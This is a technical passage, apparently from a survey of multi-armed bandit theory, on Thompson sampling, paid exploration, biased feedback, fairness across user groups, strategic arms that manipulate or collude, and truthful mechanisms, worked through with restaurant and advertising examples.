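Probability matching limits the ratio. Because the chosen arm and the best arm have the same distribution, a round's expected regret equals a sum over arms. Each term is the probability that the arm is best, multiplied by how much its expected reward would rise if the platform learned that it was best. Learning that B is best would raise its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8, so B contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and A contributes nothing. The difference between 0.5 and 0.8 also makes a visit to B informative, since a good B satisfies more diners. Large regret therefore comes with a large information gain, and Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio never exceeds $K/2$ for $K$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1.

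With two restaurants the cap is 1, so Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret over 10,000 diners is at most 82, compared with 800 for the greedy rule. If the platform had started 99% sure which restaurant was better, the entropy would be 0.056 and the bound would be 24. Few earlier regret bounds accounted for how much the principal already knew. The cap can also be lower when one arm's reward gives information about the others. If each arm's mean is a linear function of $d$ known features, the cap is $d/2$, however many arms there are.

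*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) interprets a small ratio as a sign that a substantial gain in information made up for any significant regret. This is true from the platform's point of view, but the diner who supplied the information may never come back to use it.

### What a short-sighted user would have to be paid

*Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation* (Wang and Huang, 2018) studies a principal that has to pay users to explore. In each round, a new user, who knows the rewards of all earlier users, takes the arm with the highest sum of average past reward and offered payment. The principal earns the same reward as the user and wants to keep both regret and total payments low. Users have no prior and so can't judge an untried arm, so the model lets the principal buy one trial of each arm at the start for a constant payment.

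If $m_i$ is the average past reward of arm $i$, the smallest payment that makes a user choose it is

$$\max_j m_j - m_i.$$

The payment is zero for the arm with the highest average. If users judged arms by the platform's own estimated means, the expected payment would equal the short-run loss. In the opening position of the restaurant example, the platform would pay 0.1 with probability 0.4, or 0.04 on average. Payments based on past averages can be quite different when data are scarce. After one dissatisfied diner, B's average is 0 but its posterior mean is 0.33. A user who goes by averages would want 0.6 to choose B over A, while a user who shares the platform's beliefs would want 0.27.

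The arm that causes regret can be different from the arm that requires compensation. Wang and Huang give the example of two arms with expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 whose observed averages after the first twenty observations are 0.1 and 0.9. Choosing the bad arm now causes regret of 0.8 but requires no payment, because users already prefer it. Choosing the good arm causes no regret, but the principal must pay 0.8. The user who accepts that payment receives it on top of an expected reward of 0.9. Compensation is thus a transfer from the principal to the user, whereas regret is reward that nobody receives.

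Without payments, users make the greedy choice and regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Wang and Huang prove that a principal can't avoid this cheaply. If an algorithm keeps regret below every positive power of $T$, there are Bernoulli examples in which it must pay at least on the order of

$$\sum_{i} \frac{\Delta_i \log T}{\mathrm{KL}_i}.$$

The sum is over the inferior arms. $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm $i$'s mean and the best mean, and $\mathrm{KL}_i$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily arm $i$ can be distinguished from the best arm using data. Lai and Robbins's lower bound on regret has the same form.

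Part of the proof comes from Lai and Robbins, who showed that a low-regret algorithm has to try each inferior arm about $\log T/\mathrm{KL}_i$ times. The harder part is showing that the principal can't buy these trials cheaply. A principal might wait until a run of failures lowers the best arm's average, when users will accept a small payment to try another arm. Wang and Huang calculate how much this timing could save. If the best arm succeeds at least 90% of the time, its average at the chosen moment is still, in expectation, at least about half its true mean. If the other arms succeed at most 20% of the time, each trial then costs at least about a quarter of the gap. Wang and Huang prove the bound only for examples of this kind.

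### How three algorithms limit the payments

UCB limits the size of each payment. In round $t$, Wang and Huang's version gives arm $i$ a bonus of $r_i = \sqrt{2\ln t/n_i}$, where $n_i$ is its number of trials and $m_i$ is its average reward. If UCB picks arm $i$ although arm $j$ has the highest average, then $m_i + r_i \ge m_j + r_j$, so the payment $m_j - m_i$ is at most $r_i - r_j$, which is less than the chosen arm's bonus. In round 1,000, an arm with 200 trials has a bonus of 0.26, so the payment for picking it can't exceed that. The most-tried arm has the smallest bonus, so UCB picks it only when it also has the highest average, and the payment is then zero. Adding up the bonuses gives total compensation of at most $\sum_i 16\ln T/\Delta_i$ plus a constant.

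Epsilon-greedy requires payments only in exploration rounds, because users choose the greedy arm on their own. Wang and Huang modify the algorithm to explore the arms in a fixed rotation instead of at random. The total number of exploration rounds then determines how many times each arm is explored, which simplifies the proof. The probability of exploring falls in proportion to $1/t$, and compensation is again of order $\log T$. However, individual payments can be large because the rotation includes bad arms as often as promising ones. The principal also needs to know the gap between the best two arms to set the exploration rate that the theorem requires.

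Thompson sampling has neither an exploration bonus nor rounds marked for exploration. Wang and Huang found the standard version too complex to analyse, so they altered it to work in pairs of rounds. In the first round of each pair, the user takes the arm with the highest average and needs no payment. In the second, the algorithm samples from the Beta posteriors and picks the arm with the highest sample, paying the user if that arm doesn't have the highest average. Both results update the posteriors.

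The greedy round matters to the proof because a payment can arise from uncertainty about either of two arms. With high probability, each arm $i$'s draw lies within $r_i$ of its average. If arm $i$ has the highest draw but arm $j$ had the highest average, their averages differ by at most $r_i + r_j$. Trying arm $i$ shrinks $r_i$, but standard Thompson sampling doesn't guarantee that the round also includes a trial of arm $j$. In the modified version, users have just tried arm $j$ in the greedy round, so $r_j$ shrinks too. Regret and compensation are both of order $\log T$.

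Wang and Huang tested the algorithms on nine arms with means from 0.1 to 0.9, over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 repetitions. Modified Thompson sampling had lower regret and lower compensation than UCB and the modified epsilon-greedy. On these arms, it also beat classic Thompson sampling on both measures, although the modification was made for the sake of a proof. When they varied the amount of exploration in epsilon-greedy, less compensation came with more regret.

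### Payments that bias the feedback

These results assume that paid users report honestly. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption, citing marketing research in which customers with discounts or coupons gave higher ratings. In its model, a user who receives payment $x$ reports the true reward plus a drift $f_t(x)$. The drift is zero without a payment, never falls as the payment rises, and grows by at most $l$ for each extra unit paid. The principal and later users see only the sum. The principal's own payments cause this bias, unlike the bias created by a restaurant that spends its budget on better reviews.

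Suppose the drift is exactly $l$ times the payment. When $l = 1$, a diner who receives 0.1 to try B reports 0.1 more satisfaction than the meal deserves. This equals the gap the payment was meant to offset, so B would appear as good as A on average even if its true success rate were 0.5. With a larger $l$, B would appear better than A, and users might keep choosing it after the payments stopped.

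Liu and colleagues analyse the standard forms of all three algorithms and give bounds of order $\log T$ for both regret and compensation, but the bounds depend differently on the drift. For UCB, the regret bound grows with $(l+1)^2$ and the compensation bound with $l+1$. For epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, both bounds grow in proportion to $l$ once it is large. UCB is more sensitive because drift changes the averages it uses to make the next choice, so biased feedback can lead to more payments and then to more bias. In epsilon-greedy, the number of exploratory rounds doesn't depend on the feedback, which limits how often bias can enter.

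For Thompson sampling, Liu and colleagues try to bound the number of payments. They draw each arm's sample from a Gaussian centred on its reported average, with variance $1/(n_i+1)$. A payment is due only if the arm with the highest draw does not have the highest average. They assume that any two unequal averages differ by at least some constant $\underline\Delta$, and conclude that each arm requires at most about $2\log T/\underline\Delta^2$ payments. The total drift would then be of order $\log T$, and its effect on the averages would fade as trials accumulated.

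This argument has two weaknesses. First, the averages change with the data and can come very close together, so $\underline\Delta$ may have to be tiny. With $\underline\Delta$ = 0.01 and 20,000 rounds, the bound allows about 198,000 payments per arm, which is more than the number of rounds. Second, the proof leaves out the randomness in the leading arm's draw. If the leader has three trials and a rival that is 0.1 behind has 1,000, the rival gets the higher draw 42% of the time, but the final formula in the proof gives at most 0.3%. The argument may be repairable, because a leader with so few trials will usually get more before long, but the bounds for Thompson sampling don't follow from the proof as written. Wang and Huang's greedy rounds also address the case of a leader with few trials.

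The simulations are more favourable. Liu and colleagues used nine arms with the same means as Wang and Huang's, with Gaussian noise and drift proportional to the payment:

| Algorithm | Regret: no drift | Regret: l = 1.1 | Compensation: no drift | Compensation: l = 1.1 | Payments: no drift | Payments: l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | about 350 | 854 | 277 | 423 | 1,225 | 3,374 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 160 | 317 | 186 | 115 | 273 | 308 |
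| Thompson sampling | 25 | 75 | 19 | 25 | 60 | 106 |

Without drift, the average payment was about 0.23 under UCB, 0.32 under Thompson sampling and 0.68 under epsilon-greedy. UCB required many small payments, and epsilon-greedy required fewer but larger ones. Thompson sampling cost the least in total because it required so few payments.

Drift nearly doubled epsilon-greedy's regret while its compensation fell, though unevenly across the values of $l$ tested. Compensation probably fell because inflated reports make inferior arms look closer to the leader, so users ask for less to try them. A principal that tracked only its spending would wrongly conclude that performance had improved.

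*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2025) extends paid exploration with biased feedback to infinitely many arms, such as all the prices in a range, by testing an evenly spaced grid of arms. For arms that vary along one dimension, regret and compensation are of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Both grow much faster than $\log T$, but their averages per user still fall towards zero.

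### Rankings that depend on the measure

Thompson sampling came out ahead on both measures in these simulations, where the arms' means never changed. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, let the means change. In one set of simulations, two Bernoulli arms have success probabilities that rise and fall in waves. A variation budget caps the total movement in the means over the run. The principal restarts its algorithm at regular intervals so that old data don't mislead it. Each simulation has 5,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 2,000 repetitions:

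| Variation budget | UCB: regret / compensation | Epsilon-greedy: regret / compensation | Thompson sampling: regret / compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 156.1 / 88.9 | 143.1 / 37.3 | 125.1 / 48.4 |
| 12 | 191.4 / 127.2 | 192.0 / 73.6 | 177.8 / 97.5 |
| 24 | 210.3 / 149.8 | 229.0 / 99.5 | 211.6 / 132.2 |

At the lowest budget, Thompson sampling has the lowest regret and epsilon-greedy has the lowest compensation. Thompson sampling has 18.0 units less regret than epsilon-greedy but requires 11.1 more in compensation, so it is the better choice unless the principal gives a unit of compensation more than about 1.6 times the weight of a unit of regret. At the highest budget, the two algorithms differ more in compensation than in regret, so a principal that weighs compensation and regret equally should prefer epsilon-greedy. UCB has the lowest regret at that budget, by a narrow margin.

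This ranking could not have been predicted from the theoretical bounds. Chakraborty and Chen prove regret bounds of the same order for both Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy, and the same is true of their compensation bounds. Yet Thompson sampling required 30% more compensation at the lowest budget. The bounds describe how regret and compensation grow but leave out constant factors, which can determine which algorithm is the better choice in practice.

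Another of their simulations shows that low compensation can be a sign of poor performance. Two arms with means of 0.99 and 0.01 swap places halfway through 5,000 rounds. Ordinary UCB, which averages over the whole history, had regret of 275.2 and compensation of 42.1. A version that uses only recent observations had regret of 135.1 and compensation of 53.2. Ordinary UCB paid less partly because it was slow to abandon the arm that had been better before the swap, which users were willing to choose without compensation.

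### Who bears the cost when users differ

None of the four measures shows how users share the burden of exploration. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the present one. It also shows that one group's presence can raise or lower another group's regret.

Their example has two bridges with unknown travel times. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Most of the minority can use only the bottom bridge, but 5% of them can use either. When everyone uses the system, the algorithm has plenty of data about the top bridge, so an optimistic rule such as UCB sends the drivers who have a choice over the bottom one to learn more about it. If only the minority used the system, the algorithm would have more data about the bottom bridge and would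 send those same drivers over the top. The majority's presence therefore harms the minority if the top bridge is faster and helps it if the bottom bridge is faster.

Raghavan and colleagues prove that minority regret can stay constant in one arrangement and grow with $\sqrt{T}$ in the other, and that no algorithm can always match the better of the two. The losses in their example are small because they set the difference between the bridges at $1/\sqrt{T}$. With a million drivers, about 2,500 have a choice, and each can lose at most 0.001. The result shows that additional data can make a group worse off, but not that large losses are common.

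Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, find a more systematic imbalance. Suppose one group of patients can receive treatment 1 or 2 and another can receive treatment 1 or 3, where treatment 1 is the worst and treatment 3 the best. Someone has to try treatment 1 to establish that it is inferior, and total regret is lower if the first group does, because treatment 1 is closer to its best option. Baek and Farias prove that every algorithm with the lowest possible long-run regret assigns essentially all of this testing to the group whose best option is worse. To leading order, that group does no better than it would by learning alone, while the other group benefits from its results with essentially no testing of treatment 1.

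Thompson sampling tends in the same direction because of the matching identity, by which each patient gets a treatment with exactly the probability that it is the best one available to that patient. Baek and Farias use means of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 for the three treatments in a simulation. Suppose that only the first mean is unknown. With a flat prior and Gaussian noise of variance 1, ten trials that average zero leave a 5.7% chance that treatment 1 is better than treatment 2 and a 1.3% chance that it is better than treatment 3. Thompson sampling would give treatment 1 to the two groups with those probabilities, so a patient in the worse-off group would be about four times as likely to receive it. After 25 such trials, the ratio would be about 27 to 1, and the burden would still fall mostly on that group.

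To divide the burden more evenly, Baek and Farias measure each group's gain as the fall in its regret compared with learning alone. They then maximise the sum of the logarithms of these gains, which gives the Nash bargaining solution. The sum is minus infinity if any group gains nothing, which rules out the extreme outcome. In their simulation, a UCB algorithm built on this rule spread the testing over both groups, and total regret after 3,000 rounds was only 4.7% higher.

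Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, minimise the regret of the worst-off group instead. Their algorithm repeatedly works out how much each group can contribute to testing the arms still in contention without losing too much. Sharing data helps most when the groups have many arms in common, and doesn't help at all when they share none. If G groups choose from the same K arms in every round, sharing lowers the worst-case regret per group from order $\sqrt{KT}$ to order $\sqrt{KT/G}$, so sharing among four groups can roughly halve it.

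Individuals who make their own choices can also leave exploration to others. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that, under conditions that standard algorithms satisfy, someone who watches other people learn can keep their own regret below a constant, however long the learning continues. As a remedy, *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2025) proposes compensating participants each time they choose an arm that turns out to be inferior. With high probability, their total compensation exceeds their own regret. Participants also pay for the information they receive from others, so those who benefit from the experiments help to fund them.

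## Arms that alter their own rewards

A principal's payments can bias the feedback it learns from, and a restaurant can also buy better feedback for itself. Feng and colleagues ask how many extra diners a restaurant can attract this way, and how much the principal loses. They prove that UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling all limit the damage to a small multiple of the money spent, plus the regret they would have without manipulation.

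### A budget for better reviews

In this model, each arm alters its rewards to get picked more often. Arm $i$ has a mean reward $\Delta_i$ below the best arm's and a budget $B_i$ for alterations, measured in the same units as the reward. It sees each true reward before deciding how much to change it, and it knows only its own history. Regret is calculated from the true rewards, so a diner's extra pleasure at a free meal doesn't count as better service. The best arm has no budget, because any extra picks it gained by altering its rewards would help the principal.

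Suppose one restaurant has a true mean reward of 10 and its rival has a true mean of 8. The rival uses its entire budget of 100 to raise its first diner's reward. After $n$ diners, its average is about $8 + 100/n$, which stays above 10 until $n = 50$. An algorithm that picks the restaurant with the higher average makes about 50 bad choices. Each one loses 2, so the total loss is about 100, the same as the budget.

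The principal loses about $B$ in total whatever the gap $\Delta$, because a budget of $B$ keeps an arm ahead for about $B/\Delta$ picks and the principal loses $\Delta$ on each. If the rival's true mean were 9.9, the same budget of 100 would keep it ahead for about 1,000 diners, each of whom would lose only 0.1. Spreading the budget out also makes little difference, since a rival with a mean of 8 that adds 2 to each diner's rating still runs out after 50 diners.

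A first rating of 108 requires a scale with no upper limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, Feng and colleagues consider arms that raise every reward to 1 until the budget is gone. The paper's lower bounds on the damage still hold here, apart from a term of order $\ln T$.

### The regret bounds

For each inferior arm, the bound on expected regret has one part that depends on the budget and another that grows with $\ln T$. The noise level $\sigma$ is the one in the UCB index.

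| Algorithm | Bound on the regret from each inferior arm |
|---|---|
| UCB | $\max\{3B_i,\ 81\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta_i\} + 1 + 3\Delta_i$ |
| Epsilon-greedy | $3B_i$ + a term of order $\ln T/\Delta_i$ |
| Thompson sampling | $\max\{6B_i,\ 72\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta_i\}$ + a term of order $\ln T/\Delta_i$ |

With $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the UCB bound for the rival with a mean of 8 is 380. The bound would be the same without manipulation, because the logarithmic part is larger than the part that depends on the budget until the budget exceeds about 124. The bounds hold however the arms use their budgets, even if a single party controls all the inferior arms.

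*Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (Dong and Li, 2021) extends the model to principals that pick several arms at once, such as a crowdsourcing platform that assembles a team of workers. Their modified version of UCB has regret of order $m\log T + mB_{\max}$, where $m$ is the number of arms and $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget.

### Three ways to make a bad pick

The version of Thompson sampling that Feng and colleagues analyse tries each arm once and then uses Gaussian draws, centred on each arm's reported average with variance $1/n_i$. To count the picks of an inferior arm, the proof places two thresholds between its true mean and the best mean, one-third and two-thirds of the way up. In the restaurant example these are about 8.67 and 9.33. Every pick of the rival then has one of three explanations:

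| Explanation | Limit on the expected number of picks | Does the budget enter? |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's average is inflated: it is above 8.67 | $\max\{6B_i/\Delta_i,\ 144\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta_i^2\} + 1$ | Yes |
| Its average is below 8.67, but its draw is unusually high: above 9.33 | $18\ln T/\Delta_i^2 + 1$ | No |
| Its average and draw are both below these thresholds, but the best arm's draw is even lower | of order $\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ | No |

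The budget matters only in the first row because it can affect the algorithm only through the rival's average. After $6B_i/\Delta_i$ picks, which is 300 in the example, the money can raise the average by at most 0.33. Luck would have to supply another 0.33 to lift it over the threshold. With $\sigma = 1$, the average of 300 rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.06, so this is very unlikely. (The theorem has 72 where this row has 144, but the difference disappears into its logarithmic term.)

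In the second row, the average is already below the threshold, so it doesn't matter whether the arm inflated it. As the rival is picked more often, its draws cluster around its average, and after about $18\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ picks they rarely exceed 9.33.

The case in the third row makes Thompson sampling harder to analyse than UCB. UCB's bonus keeps the best arm's index above its true mean with high probability, even when the arm has few trials. UCB then picks an inferior arm only if that arm's index is too high, which becomes less likely with each pick. Thompson sampling has no such bonus. If the best restaurant's only rating so far is 8, its draw exceeds 9.33 with probability 0.09, so the algorithm may need about 11 attempts to get a draw that high. If the rating is 6, it may need more than 2,000, and more data about the rival wouldn't reduce either number.

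The proof therefore has to average the waiting time over all possible ratings of the best restaurant. If the true mean is 10 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a first rating of 6 or less has a probability of about 0.00003. Such ratings are rare enough to keep the average wait finite, and the wait becomes negligible once the best restaurant has a long record. Manipulation can't change this because the best restaurant's ratings are honest. Rounds that the rival wins with an inflated average don't count towards the wait because the first row already includes them.

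The constants in the third row are large. In the example, the proof allows about 3,600 picks of this kind, compared with about 330 in the first row and 40 in the second. The bound therefore shows how regret grows with the budget, but it is a poor forecast of regret over 10,000 rounds.

### A guarantee that needs no true prior

This analysis is frequentist. Like Agrawal and Goyal's bound, which it extends, the result holds for any true means and doesn't depend on anyone believing the prior. The algorithm uses the Gaussian posterior only to generate the draws. The rewards don't have to be Gaussian, as long as extreme values are no more likely than under a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$.

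Manipulation makes the posterior wrong, which would cause problems for a proof that relied on it. After a first rating of 108, Thompson sampling draws the rival's mean from a distribution centred on 108 with a standard deviation of 1, which practically rules out the true value of 8. The algorithm still chooses each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best, but those probabilities are no longer reasonable beliefs. Russo and Van Roy's bound on Bayesian regret assumes that the probabilities are reasonable, so their argument doesn't apply to manipulated rewards.

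### Why spending everything at once works against UCB

Feng and colleagues call the strategy in the example lump-sum investing, and it isn't obviously the best way to spend a budget. A restaurant that spends everything on its first diner gets many early picks, but each pick shrinks its UCB bonus and dilutes the money's effect on its average rating, while its rivals keep their large bonuses. The restaurant might do better to wait until those bonuses have shrunk.

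Against UCB, an arm's dominant strategy is lump-sum investing, which means spending its whole budget at once. This is the arm's best choice whatever the other arms do. The proof uses coupling to compare a run in which arm $i$ invests this way with a run in which it follows some different plan. The tenth pull of any given arm yields the same true reward in both runs, even if it happens in a different round.

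A rival's index depends only on its own record, so UCB picks the rivals in the same order in both runs if we leave out the rounds that go to arm $i$. Suppose that at some round arm $i$ has had equally many picks in each run. Every rival then has the same record in both runs, and arm $i$ has the same true rewards. The only difference is that arm $i$'s total includes its whole budget in the lump-sum run and at most that much in the other. Its index is therefore at least as high in the lump-sum run, and if UCB picks arm $i$ next in the other run, it also does so in the lump-sum run. This means arm $i$ never has fewer picks in the lump-sum run than in the other.

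The proof relies on each arm seeing only its own history. If restaurants could watch one another's ratings, a rival might respond to the early spending, making its record differ between the two runs.

When all the inferior arms spend in this way, regret is at least

$$\Delta_{\min}\sum_i \frac{B_i}{2\Delta_i} - O\!\left(\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_{\min}}\right),$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. With one inferior arm, the first term is half of its budget. For budgets that are large compared with $\ln T$, the upper bound therefore has the right order, and assuming that the arms act rationally doesn't improve it.

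The same lower bound holds for epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling if the arms use lump-sum investing, but nobody has shown that the arms should invest this way. Feng and colleagues left this question open and attributed the difficulty to the algorithms' extra randomness. For Thompson sampling, the coupling argument fails at the step about the order in which rivals are picked. A rival is picked only if its draw beats arm $i$'s draw as well as those of the other rivals. While arm $i$ has an inflated average of 12, a new restaurant that averages 9 after one trial is more likely to beat it than an established restaurant that averages 10 after a hundred. Once arm $i$'s average falls to 8, the established restaurant is more likely to beat it. Arm $i$'s spending therefore affects which rivals get picked and what the algorithm learns about them.

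The question appears to be open. An answer would show how we should expect restaurants to behave, and it might show that rational manipulation harms Thompson sampling less than the worst case does. It could not show that manipulation does more harm than the worst case, because the upper bound already covers every strategy.

### Simulations and limits

Feng and colleagues simulated three arms with means of 5, 8 and 10 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 10,000 rounds each. The two inferior arms each had a budget of 0, 10 or 100 and spent it at once. With budgets of 0 or 10, the ordinary logarithmic regret dominated. With budgets of 100, regret climbed steeply at first and then levelled off.

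The arithmetic of the restaurant example explains this shape. A budget of 100 keeps the arm with a mean of 8 ahead for about 50 picks and the arm with a mean of 5 ahead for about 20. Each arm reduces the principal's total reward by about 100, and almost all of this loss falls on the first 70 or so users, leaving the other 9,900 nearly unaffected.

Final regret rose roughly in line with the total budget for all three algorithms, no matter how the budget was divided among the inferior arms. Giving the best arm a budget too made little difference, because its effect was diluted over thousands of picks. Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB and epsilon-greedy. But the arms in this test used a strategy known to be optimal only against UCB, so one designed against Thompson sampling might raise its regret more.

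The guarantee assumes that nobody can lower the best arm's reward, so it doesn't cover a restaurant that posts fake complaints about a better competitor. Outside attackers who can corrupt any arm's rewards are far more dangerous, because a budget of order $\ln T$ can be enough to make the regret of UCB or epsilon-greedy grow in proportion to $T$.

Second, the budgets have to be small relative to the number of rounds. A restaurant that can add 2 to every diner's rating indefinitely has a budget of $2T$, which makes the bound useless. This could easily happen if each extra diner brings in more profit than the discount costs. The model assumes a fixed budget, so it leaves out restaurants that pay for new discounts with the proceeds of earlier ones.

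### Arms that keep part of the reward

The result also depends on the arms' incentives. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models an arm that receives the reward itself, decides how much to pass on to the principal and keeps the rest. The arm benefits from being picked only through what it keeps. A contractor who saves money by doing careless work is in this position.

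In one example, one arm always receives 1 when picked and another always receives 0.8. If they compete, the first arm passes slightly more than 0.8 on to the principal, gets nearly all the picks and keeps about 0.2 per round, while the second gets nothing. If neither passes anything on, the algorithm can't tell them apart and picks them about equally often. The first arm then keeps 0.5 per round on average and the second keeps 0.4, so both do better than if they competed, and the principal receives nothing.

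The algorithm's regret looks low in this case because regret compares what the principal received with what it would have received from the other arm, which was also offering nothing.

When each arm can see what the other passes on, the arms can sustain collusion by threatening that if one ever passes on anything, the other will pass on its full reward from then on. Braverman and colleagues show that arms can also collude when they see only which arm gets picked. With two arms, the one that has been picked less often passes on a tiny amount if it is also less likely to be picked next, which keeps the shares nearly equal. If it still falls far behind, it starts passing on its full reward. The principal's total revenue grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, so its average revenue per round falls towards zero. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms*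 (2024) describes a similar equilibrium for arms that can send messages to their neighbours.

These theorems apply to algorithms that have low regret even when an adversary chooses the rewards. The guarantees for Thompson sampling assume that each arm's true rewards come from a fixed distribution, so the theorems don't automatically cover it. Still, an arm's threat to pass on its full reward doesn't depend on how the algorithm explores, and there is no obvious reason Thompson sampling would be immune.

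In a model between these two, arms want to be picked but dislike effort. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) lets workers make real improvements to their output through extra effort, or save effort by doing worse work. The workers can't see whom the platform picks, which prevents the kind of collusion that Braverman and colleagues describe. For a class of algorithms that includes UCB and epsilon-greedy, there is an equilibrium in which the best workers perform at their highest level, if everyone knows what that level is and at least two workers can reach it.

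### Paying for honesty

If arms can keep their rewards, the principal can get more by changing the rules. The mechanism in Braverman and colleagues first picks each arm once and treats the amount the arm passes on as a claim about its mean. It then picks the arm with the highest claim in nearly every remaining round and requires it to pass on the second-highest claim each time. If the arm ever passes on a different amount, the principal stops picking it. In the example, the principal would receive about 0.8 per round instead of nothing. No mechanism can guarantee the principal more than the second-highest mean.

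The arms tell the truth because of extra picks at the end, when they can keep everything. An arm that claims $w$ pays $w$ at the start and later gets about $u + \ln w$ extra picks, where $u$ is a constant. If its true mean is $\mu$, the part of its expected gain that depends on the claim is

$$\mu \ln w - w.$$

The derivative is $\mu/w - 1$, which is zero when $w = \mu$, so an arm does best by claiming its true mean. This works only if the arm can pass on its mean even in a round when it received less.

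*Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) removes that requirement. In its setting, an arm can hide a success but can't invent one, as when a shop conceals a sale from an advertising platform. The principal picks the arms in rotation and drops any arm whose reported average is clearly below the leader's. The last remaining arm gets all the later picks, but if its reports fall clearly below the runner-up's average, the game ends and the arm loses its bonus.

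The principal pays bonuses only at the end. The winner gets back the amount by which its reports exceeded the runner-up's average. Each of the other arms gets a bonus that increases as its reported average gets closer to the winner's. These bonuses make reporting every reward in full a dominant strategy. In the example, the winner hands over 1 per round and later gets back 0.2 per round, which again leaves the principal with about 0.8.

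Elimination keeps these bonuses small. If the exploration phase has a fixed length, an arm can keep its rewards for the whole phase, so the bonus for honesty has to grow with the phase's length. Eliminating arms early for low reports gives an arm that hides its rewards less time to profit. Regret against the second-highest mean, including the bonuses, is of order $\log T$ divided by the gaps between the arms. Under the same restriction on reports, the regret of Braverman and colleagues' mechanism is of order $T^{2/3}$.

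### Catching false descriptions

Other designs deal with arms that lie about their features, such as a restaurant that misdescribes its menu. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) models arms that see their true features in each round and may report different ones. The reward still depends on the true features, so it can reveal a false report.

*COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses the other providers' data to predict how much reward a provider should have earned if its description were true. If even a pessimistic version of this prediction exceeds an optimistic estimate based on the provider's actual rewards, the provider has probably exaggerated. The method involves no payments, but it guarantees honesty only approximately. By lying when everyone else is honest, a provider can gain on the order of $d\sqrt{T}$ extra picks, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number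 of features and $T$ is the number of rounds. With five features and 10,000 rounds, $d\sqrt{T}$ is 500.

Li and Zhong (2026), in *MESHA*, object that this approach relies on estimates that can fail when several providers lie at once. Their own algorithm helps a platform find the best job candidate in a fixed number of interviews. In each stage, the platform interviews all remaining candidates equally often, and the algorithm checks each profile only against that candidate's own interviews. It permanently eliminates candidates whose interviews fell clearly short of their profiles and narrows the rest to about half of the original number, then a quarter, and so on.

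Interviewing every candidate equally often keeps the best one from being ignored. Some efficient algorithms instead use the candidates' reported profiles to choose whom to interview. Li and Zhong show that weaker candidates can coordinate their profiles so that such an algorithm never interviews the best one. In their simulation with eight candidates and 800 interviews, one such algorithm failed in every run.

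Under any Nash equilibrium, where no candidate can gain by changing strategy alone, MESHA is provably unlikely to choose someone much worse than the best candidate. However, with eight candidates and three features, the theorem covers errors of 0.1, on a scale where no candidate's quality exceeds 1, only after more than a billion interviews. The good results in the paper's much smaller simulations therefore don't follow from the theorem.

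None of these checks on features would stop the restaurant that buys better ratings, because they rely on comparing a description with true rewards, and in Feng and colleagues' model the rewards are false. Li and Zhong leave manipulated rewards to future work.

### Whether separate phases help

Clear phases make some of these incentive proofs easier. Braverman and colleagues can work backwards from the last phase, where an arm keeps everything because nothing it pays affects its later picks. In the middle phase, the winning arm faces a fixed price and pays it if its mean is high enough. Only the opening claim remains, and the formula above settles it. In MESHA, a false profile can't change how many interviews a candidate gets within a stage, so the proof only has to consider the check and the ranking at the end. Under Thompson sampling, by contrast, every reported reward changes the probabilities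 of all later picks.

Phases aren't essential for predicting how arms will behave, though. UCB has none, yet Feng and colleagues could identify an arm's best strategy because UCB's choices follow from the data without random draws. That strategy was to manipulate as much as possible, so predictable arms aren't necessarily honest. The designs that do achieve honesty combine phases with bonuses or the threat of elimination, which makes it hard to say how much of their success comes from the phases.

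Ben Yahmed and colleagues suspect it would be difficult to make UCB truthful by adding suitable bonuses. According to earlier work they cite on bandit mechanisms, a truthful mechanism must use each round either to explore without using what the principal has learned or to exploit without affecting the principal's later choices. Thompson sampling explores and exploits in the same round.

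## Arms that bid: payments that make honesty worthwhile

The idea that a truthful mechanism has to explore and exploit in different rounds comes from research on online advertising auctions. In this setting, the party behind each arm knows a number that the principal needs, such as what a click is worth to an advertiser or what a repair costs a plumber. The party reports this number as a bid, and nobody inflates the rewards. The principal has to learn each arm's quality from experience and also set payments that make an honest bid worthwhile.

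### A price that depends on an unseen click

*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies a website with space for one ad. Each advertiser states what a click is worth to it only once, before the first of $T$ rounds. In each round the site shows one ad and sees whether the user clicks on it. The site charges the advertisers after the last round. The site wants to maximise welfare, the total value of the clicks to the advertisers. Payments don't affect welfare because they only move money between the advertisers and the site.

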